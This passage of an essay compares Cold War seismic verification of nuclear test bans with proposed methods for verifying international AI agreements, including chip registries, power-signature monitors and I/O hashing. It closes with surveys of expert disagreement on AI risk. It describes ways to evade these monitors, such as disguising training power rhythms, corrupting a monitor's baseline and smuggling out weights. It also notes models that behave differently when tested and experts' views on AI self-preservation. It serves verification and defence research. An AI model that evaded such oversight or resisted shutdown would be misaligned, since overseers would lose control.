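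Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new American data. When scientists from both sides met again in November 1959, as Technical Working Group 2, they disagreed about almost everything. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the quarrel from the verbatim records. Soviet scientists attacked the standard American seismograph, and no American would criticise it. The Soviet scientists also wanted to discard readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, which they considered unreliable. The American statistician John Tukey replied that other statisticians would find this very peculiar.

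The two sides fitted different lines to much the same data, where M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons:

- United States: M = 3.65 + log₁₀(Y)
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀(Y)

At 20 kilotons the two formulas differ by only about 0.1 in magnitude, but at 1 kiloton the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The Americans therefore estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test, while the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. The data were thinnest for small explosions, which mattered most to a complete ban.

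Barth found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to stress disagreement. Yet each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. This seems to support Krebs's worry that experts may simply reflect their own country's interests. Shared training in physics did not prevent the split when there were only a few data points and several defensible ways to treat them.

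### Vela Uniform

In late December 1958 the White House appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner, president of the research organisation Associated Universities, to see whether better seismology could rescue the Geneva network. The panel's January findings, in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, included several improvements that would not require more staffed posts. Each post could have 100 seismometers instead of 10, making weak signals easier to distinguish from noise. Engineers could also lower instruments into deep holes, away from surface disturbance, or fill the gaps between posts with automatic stations 170 kilometres apart.

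The panel also proposed a new way to identify earthquakes, using the waves that travel along the surface. These waves are slower than P waves, and their pattern in an earthquake differs from that in an explosion. The panel cautiously estimated that analysts could use them to recognise at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. It complained that governments had supported seismology less than many other sciences, and urged the United States to supply new instruments to the world's stations, even if it had to do so alone.

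The result was Project Vela Uniform, a Defense Department research programme on detecting and identifying underground explosions. Jacobson and Stein report that Congress gave the wider Vela programme about $51 million for fiscal years 1960 and 1961. According to Barth, government funding for seismology grew more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s and turned a small academic subject into a large enterprise that also involved industry and the military.

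Its best-known product was a worldwide network of standard seismographs. Most observatories lacked properly calibrated instruments at the end of the Second World War, as the National Academies note, so researchers could not easily compare records from different countries. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey offered stations modern equipment in exchange for copies of their records. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* puts the total at about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world by the early 1970s. The designers tuned the instruments to catch surface waves from very small events.

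The network was open science with a military purpose. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the United States presented the stations to host countries as a contribution to basic seismology and did not disclose their full surveillance role.

By the summer of 1962 the research had changed the American estimates again, this time mostly for the better. Washington had been estimating the number of Soviet earthquakes by extrapolating from records made in 1932 and 1936. With newer data, the expected number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 fell from about 600 a year to 170. Placing seismometers in deep holes made them five to ten times as sensitive. But a 5-kiloton American test in a New Mexico salt bed in December 1961 brought an unpleasant surprise. Stations as far away as Finland and Japan detected it, but American scientists working from the seismic signals put the explosion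 80 miles down instead of 1,200 feet. They would have called it an earthquake if they had not already known it was a test.

Based on the new findings, the United States proposed fewer inspections and agreed to let each country staff its own stations. The Soviet Union dismissed these changes as details, since the Americans still insisted on some obligatory inspections. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. American officials also no longer wanted meetings like the one in 1959. According to Jacobson and Stein, the officials seriously doubted that scientists could act apolitically in such a setting, and preferred to settle the technical questions at home before explaining their conclusions to others.

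### One reading, two yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, with its limit of 150 kilotons, made yield the main question. Seismologists generally relate magnitude (m) to yield in kilotons (Y) with a formula of this form:

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

The constants a and b depend on the test site. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for explosions below the water table in Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Suppose stations around the world measure a Soviet test at magnitude 6.0.

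- With Nevada's constants, log₁₀(Y) = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.57, so the yield is about 370 kilotons.
- With Semipalatinsk's constants, log₁₀(Y) = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ 2.07, so the yield is about 117 kilotons.

An explosion at the 150-kiloton limit would register a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. The same reading could therefore be a gross violation by the Nevada formula and well within the limit by the Semipalatinsk one, so the Soviet Union could be accused of exceeding the limit with any test between those magnitudes.

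The difference arises because Nevada lies in a geologically active region, where the upper mantle, the layer beneath the crust, absorbs more of the waves' energy. Semipalatinsk sits on older, more stable ground that transmits the waves better. The only published yields American analysts had were for American tests, so they had to start from the Nevada data and guess how much to subtract for the Soviet site.

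Estimates of this correction ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4 magnitude units. For the magnitude 6.0 test, subtracting 0.1 lowers the Nevada figure to about 280 kilotons, subtracting 0.3 lowers it to about 158, and subtracting 0.4 lowers it to about 119. An accusation that a test broke the limit could therefore depend on a few tenths of a unit that specialists still disputed. In 1984 the Reagan administration called several Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the limit.

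The Soviet side had supplied a clue much earlier. In 1960 it set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan and reported that the signal matched that of a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter rejected this because the Soviets had given no confirmatory details. Khalturin and colleagues find the claim understandable, given what seismologists now know about the two regions. Latter's objection was reasonable at the time, and the secrecy that provoked it probably delayed both sides by years.

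### How the yield dispute ended

Seismologists narrowed the range partly by measuring each explosion in more than one way. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated yields for 96 explosions at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site, using P-wave magnitude and two other measures of size. The Lg wave was one useful alternative, since it travels through the crust and largely avoids the mantle beneath the test site.

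Researchers still needed explosions of known yield to calibrate these methods, and only the Soviet government could provide those. It began to do so in the late 1980s. American academics set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan in 1986, and in 1988 each government let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Soviet scientists then published yields for several older tests. Ringdal (1989) compared four of them with seismic records and found that Lg waves tracked the published yields much more closely than P waves did.

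The larger corrections became generally accepted, and most of the apparent violations disappeared. Later estimates put the largest explosion at Shagan River, in July 1973, at about 193 kilotons, but the two governments had not yet signed the treaty. Nobody can rule out a later test slightly above 150 kilotons, because seismology cannot reliably distinguish 155 kilotons from 145. In 1990 the two governments added a protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty finally entered into force.

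Outsiders have been able to test the published Soviet figures against seismic records. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a re-analysis of the Semipalatinsk records, found a remarkably good fit with yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. False figures would have had to match decades of recordings in other countries' archives.

### Why rivals could use the evidence

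A superpower could try to muffle a nuclear explosion, but it could not alter the seismic records made in other countries, such as Sweden or Peru. When France tested a bomb under the Sahara in May 1962, stations in 65 countries reported it to the US Coast and Geodetic Survey within six weeks, according to figures that the Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal presented in Geneva.

A government could alter seismic records made on its own soil, so the Western experts in 1958 would not rely on existing Soviet stations. Swapping a few wires on a seismograph makes a push look like a pull, and so can make an explosion look like an earthquake. Control of the instruments therefore remained a political issue even when everyone accepted the physics.

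Academics could also do much of the work without access to a weapon. Several members of Berkner's panel were university scientists, and the standard network gave researchers outside government good records to study. They could check official claims about Soviet tests and publish their reasons if they disagreed.

Finally, seismologists could estimate the uncertainty in their yield figures. If the magnitude 6.0 reading is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of between about 86 and 159 kilotons. An official who hears only "117 kilotons" may think the test was clearly legal, but the range extends above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, so the reading can't establish whether the test was legal. The range is reliable only if the formula is right, and for years the choice of formula was the larger source of error.

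Governments built the network that now monitors nuclear tests to verify the comprehensive test ban of 1996. It has about 300 stations, which record seismic and sound waves and sample the air. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the network has had no known major failures.

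## Could AI verification research play the part that seismology played?

Satellites can detect the heat from a data centre that trains a frontier model. But a foreign government cannot tell from the heat what the chips are computing, so AI has no equivalent of the P wave. Most methods for checking an AI agreement would need equipment or people on site, and therefore the host country's consent.

Even so, researchers have recorded the electrical signals of real AI chips, though only one chip at a time, and have published detailed designs for monitoring devices that nobody has built yet. The field is roughly where test-ban seismology was in 1958, with plausible methods and very few observations to test them on.

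### What would inspectors need to know?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have drafted an agreement that gives an idea of what governments might want to check. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. The draft would ban initial training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

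*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the work a country declares from the work it does not. If a company declares a training run, inspectors need to confirm that the run produced the model as the company describes, and that the model has the properties the company claims, such as a particular evaluation result. They also need to confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

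Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to detect cheating: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. A country that defeated one would still have to get past the others. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably evade the technical methods until engineers substantially improve them.

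Most of the questions have a rough counterpart in seismology.

| What inspectors would ask | Nearest task in seismology | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Detecting an event | Registries, location checks, satellite images |
| What work did a data centre do? | Telling an explosion from an earthquake | Power meters, traffic records, re-running declared work |
| How much compute did a training run use? | Estimating yield | Chip counts and running time, meters on chips |
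| What can the model do? | None | Evaluations |

Seismologists estimated yield, the same quantity that the 1974 treaty limited. An AI agreement that limited compute would use it as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which also depend on many other things. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors could verify a technical limit perfectly and still not know whether the limit reduced the risk.

### How much compute?

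Inspectors who knew what was in a data centre could estimate its compute with simple arithmetic. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they average 40% of their full speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This data centre would perform that much computation in about three days.

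The 40% figure is the least certain. The total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% and about 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50%, a narrower range than American analysts faced when they estimated Soviet yields.

The total does not show what the chips were doing, though. If inspectors could match 95% of it to declared work, the unmatched 5% would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold. A small accounting error at a very large data centre could therefore hide a training run that the rules were meant to cover.

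Regulators do not yet make even this simple check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its own operations. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through software, so a meter that a rival government could trust would need new hardware.

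### Finding the chips

A chip registry would start at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Officials could give each chip an identity as it left the production line, then record every sale and move until someone destroyed it. Inspectors visiting a data centre would compare the chips they found with the registry.

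Between visits, a location check could show whether a chip had moved. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip answers using a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because networks add delays. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

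Neither method would find chips that their owners acquired before the registry began and chose not to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that, as violations came to need less compute, the search for hidden chips would fail first. In satellite images, analysts can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and they recognise them mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings of that size to check.

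According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only at large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably do much better. Even so, an agreement would begin with many chips whose location one side had to take on trust.

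Developers can also spread a training run across many small sites connected by the internet, though this loses some efficiency. Rahman concludes that this could defeat rules based on the assumption that frontier training needs one large, visible cluster. He recommends chip tracking, financial investigation, whistleblower protection and stricter registration rules. Seismologists never had this problem, since a nuclear explosion happens in one place.

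### Telling training from other work

During training, the chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. During inference, when the chips answer users' requests, power use has no such regular cycle. In principle, a meter on the data centre's power supply could distinguish the two without relying on the operator's computers.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea, which is probably the closest that AI verification comes to seismology. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. With a meter that took only two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings.

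Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only one worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

The false-alarm rate for a full day was 0.1%. At that rate, inspectors who watched 100 honest data centres and tested each day separately would get about 37 false alarms a year. The Geneva experts expected a comparable number of unidentified events in 1958, and the two governments argued for years about inspecting those.

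All of these results come from simulated data, not from meters at a working data centre, so the detection rates depend on how well the simulation imitates one. Even the Geneva experts had data from one real underground explosion. Other kinds of computing with a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms.

Two experiments have used a real chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other conditions, including an idle chip. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

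They also tried to fool the program with four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. When they tested it on a disguise it had not learned from, it still detected training at least 99% of the time for three of the four. For the fourth, the rate fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a chip updates a model's weights, and the rate rose to at least 98%.

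In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a monitor that learned to recognise the declared work rather than training, and flagged anything that did not match. Inspectors would therefore not have to predict every way that training could be disguised. In a day of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

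This monitor's reliability depends on the recording it learns from. If inspectors leave out some of the declared work, the monitor raises constant alarms and they will notice the mistake. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test it by running known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of corruption. The experiment also used a very small model on a single chip, while frontier training uses many thousands of chips.

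### Recording traffic and re-running work

A power reading may show that a chip is doing inference, but not which model it is running. To check that, inspectors would need records of what went into and came out of the data centre. Companies will not hand these over, because they contain customers' messages and the output of the companies' most valuable models.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, presented a way round this at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. Their design relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that acts as its fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The system would work in four steps:

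1. Engineers put a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each message's addressing information where an operator could hide a signal. It then sends the messages out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries very little information.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the full text.
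4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching requests and answers to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hashes.

A match shows that the cluster did the work being checked. If inspectors confirm enough of the declared work, they can also conclude that the cluster had little time left for anything else.

Two rival governments would probably never agree on a processor to trust, so Cankaya and colleagues designed the system without one. A splitter in the optical fibre gives each side its own copy of the light signal, so the operator can see that only hashes reach the inspectors. The device also needs random numbers that neither side can control. Each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the device combines the two.

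The inspectors could try to cheat too. If each hash covered a single word of an answer, they could hash all of the roughly 200,000 words in the model's vocabulary and look for the match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by having each hash cover a longer stretch of text.

Storage would be affordable. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of text a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

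The inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the work. Suppose 1% of the records are false and inspectors re-run 300 of them, chosen at random. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. That chance is practically the same whether the log contains a million records or a billion, so a small team could check a very large data centre.

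Rarer cheating takes more re-runs to find. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 re-runs would have only a 26% chance of catching one, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that inspectors would need 3,200 to reach 96%. The re-runs also have to be reliable. If a re-run exposed a false record only half the time, the 95% chance of detection in the first example would fall to about 78%. Inspectors also can't find unlogged work by sampling the log.

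Reliability is a difficulty because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same request. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so small changes in the order of the steps can change the result. A check that tolerates these differences also leaves room for hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could use this room to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Engineers have recently made some models' answers exactly repeatable, which would remove most of the room for hidden data.

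The design also assumes that information can leave the building only through cables fitted with the device, so someone would still have to guard the site. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months. Their idea builds on the "digital perimeters" that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposed a year earlier.

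### Sealed computing

In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read, then signs a statement of which program it ran. A company could use this to prove that it had run a particular evaluation on a particular model without revealing the model's weights.

Nvidia's H100 already has such an area, but Ansari judges that the technology needs more research before governments could rely on it. The versions in Ansari's survey worked on only one chip at a time. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors. China would also have to trust keys that an American company built into the chip.

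Even a perfect seal would prove only that a test took place and what the result was, not that the test would have revealed a dangerous ability.

### Inspectors and rules on research

Inspectors could visit data centres now to count the chips, compare serial numbers with a registry and ask the staff what the machines were doing. Ansari rates inspection as ready to use, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one for ideas that might apply to AI.

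Koopmanschap and Barten add that if no instrument can show what a data centre is doing, inspectors can still confirm that it is switched off, which is much easier. A government would agree to a shutdown only if it was very worried, but with this fallback an agreement would not have to wait for every verification method to work.

Rules on research would be much harder to check than rules on compute. The test-ban treaties left weapon designers free to work on paper and on computers. An AI agreement could also leave research unrestricted, but better algorithms let developers train a stronger model with the same compute, so a compute limit would gradually lose its effect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt to AI progress would therefore have to restrict some research too.

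Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas fail when developers try them at a larger scale, so researchers who wanted to confirm theirs would need more chips and would be easier to detect.

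Most of Scher's 28 suggestions for checking research concern people and their records, such as rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and AI reviews of a company's code. Some have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. The convention also lets a member state request a short-notice inspection of another member, which cannot refuse, but no state has ever requested one.

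These methods may work for a while, because only a few tens of thousands of people are likely to have the relevant skills. They will work less well as AI systems take over more of the research. An AI system is easy to copy, and inspectors could not interview its colleagues or wait for one of them to come forward.

### Can verification come before trust?

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks governments are wrong to follow the common suggestion of rebuilding trust before cooperating. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Dong writes that Cold War arms control "did not wait for trust". The two sides used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections so that neither had to depend on the other's good intentions.

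Dong describes a deadlock between China and the United States that more goodwill would not break. Chinese officials suspect that safety tests serve American companies, because American institutions designed the tests around those companies' models. American officials, for their part, see Chinese safety pledges that no outsider can check. Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere jointly decide which abilities to test for and what evidence to require, and develop checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets.

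In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) also thinks that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Protecting secrets matters more for AI than it did for a test ban. A distant seismograph revealed an explosion's size but very little about the bomb's design, whereas inspecting a data centre's traffic and code could expose what a competitor would want to steal.

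The history of seismology supports Dong only in part. Project Vela Uniform improved American methods while the two governments trusted each other very little. But the yield dispute ended only after the Soviet Union let American instruments into its test site, and by then political relations had already begun to improve.

AI inspectors would need that kind of access from the start. Researchers can build and attack prototypes in their own countries without trusting anyone, so Dong's order makes sense for the research. That order is less convincing for installing a rival's meter in a working data centre, which a government might refuse for the same reasons the Soviet Union resisted inspections.

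Third countries would also have a smaller role in AI verification. A government that doubted an American or Soviet claim about a nuclear test could consult its own seismic records. But if Chinese and American inspectors disagreed about a power reading from a data centre in Nevada, a third country such as Sweden would have no reading of its own to consult.

Dong acknowledges other difficulties. Governments would still argue about where to draw the line and whose test data to use. Models are opaque, companies update them often, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Seismologists didn't face that last problem, because rock transmits waves the same way whether or not anyone is recording. Dong therefore wants continuous checks that the two sides design together, instead of a one-time certificate for each model.

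Time may be the most serious problem. According to Ansari, the methods that a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such hardware, and it would take another four years to spread widely. If work began today, the hardware would be in wide use between mid-2032 and late 2034. In the meantime, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would weaken any registry that depends on a few factories.

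Devices that engineers can attach to existing chips would be quicker, and most recent experiments have focused on them. The devices would also be easier to replace when someone found a way to beat them.

### Who is doing the work?

The field is small, judging by how often the same people and equipment appear. Mauricio Baker led the six-layer study and co-wrote the paper on data-centre power. Gabriel Kulp worked on the six-layer study and one of the single-chip experiments. Both single-chip experiments used an H200 belonging to Amodo Design, an engineering company. Several authors worked through MATS, a research training programme, rather than in permanent laboratories.

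In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026). They called for "an international effort" and said that the necessary tools do not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A few pilots are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a system the company is building on a rack of H200s, which combines cable taps with re-running. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100s, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so outsiders will not have to rely on the developers' word.

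Amodo cites Project Vela as an inspiration, but AI verification has had no program on that scale. Baker and colleagues list funding among the field's unsolved problems and suggest government institutes, philanthropists and the Pentagon's research agency as possible sources.

Chinese researchers have started to take part. In November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss how to turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims, and describe three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, and accept that some methods are more mature than others.

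Chinese engineers could contribute data on Chinese chips, which Western researchers cannot easily get elsewhere. Both single-chip experiments used a chip designed by Nvidia, and nobody knows how well the results would carry over to Chinese chips. Inspectors who learned to recognise training from Nvidia's chips alone could make mistakes in a Chinese data centre, much as American analysts did when they applied Nevada's formula to Soviet tests.

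## Do AI researchers agree enough about risk to advise with one voice?

AI researchers broadly agree about what today's systems can do. They disagree about when much more capable systems will arrive, whether people could lose control of them, and what governments should do. More evidence could settle some of these disputes but not others. Bethe and Teller fought over policy but accepted the same physics. If AI researchers likewise disagreed only about policy, they could still give governments a common set of facts.

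### What researchers can already measure

The best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, have risen from 36% in 2023 to around 95% now, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Researchers argue about what scores like these mean, though few dispute the scores themselves. A model may have memorised published answers, or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

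Better tests could narrow this kind of disagreement, but other facts are available only inside companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems' share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Outsiders can use this figure only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

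### Forecasts

In October 2023, Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116. The two events sound almost the same, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

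More recent dates come from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In spring 2026 its organisers asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records in many fields, had a median year of 2047.

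These dates may be too late, because the same panel has underestimated progress before. The median expert once predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected that by the end of the year a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed. But a few coding tests are weak evidence about all office jobs.

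Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consulted just one expert should therefore still expect a forecast with a wide range.

### How many researchers fear a catastrophe?

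The 2023 survey also produced the best-known figure on extreme risk. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high figures, which pulled the mean well above the median.

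Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. The survey's organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they used four versions of the question, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This answers the complaint about wording fairly well, but it does not show that people who have never seriously considered a question can give a meaningful probability for it.

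A larger survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports how 4,260 people who had written AI papers answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of making AI systems do what humans intend. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

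The two results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of damaging misinformation at nearly 100% could reasonably name misinformation as the main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, but it is good evidence only of how researchers rank their concerns, not of how likely they think extinction is. The replies also date from June and July 2024, and fewer than 8% of the people invited completed the survey.

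Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned a smaller and more specialised group in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, and could see other people's reasons and revise their own answers. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

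"Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. The costliest hurricanes have each caused more than $100 billion in losses, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anything close to extinction. The experts also had several different catastrophes in mind. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm. An expert who worries most about unemployment would probably want a different treaty from one who worries most about weapons.

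### Tool or agent?

Researchers seem to differ mainly about how AI systems behave, and less about what matters morally. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and found that most of the differences were about causes and predictions. An earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and came to a similar conclusion, but their views barely changed. If the dispute is about causes, evidence could in principle resolve it, though discussion alone evidently isn't enough.

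*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, while the other expected future systems to be agents beyond human control. The table gives each group's average agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
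|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups are surprisingly close on whether advanced AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but much further apart on whether people could simply switch such systems off. All three think, on average, that technical researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

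Field found that 63% of respondents knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that safety advocates should explain their concepts better. That may be right, but the pattern may also reflect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so the averages for that group are rough.

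### The alarmed position

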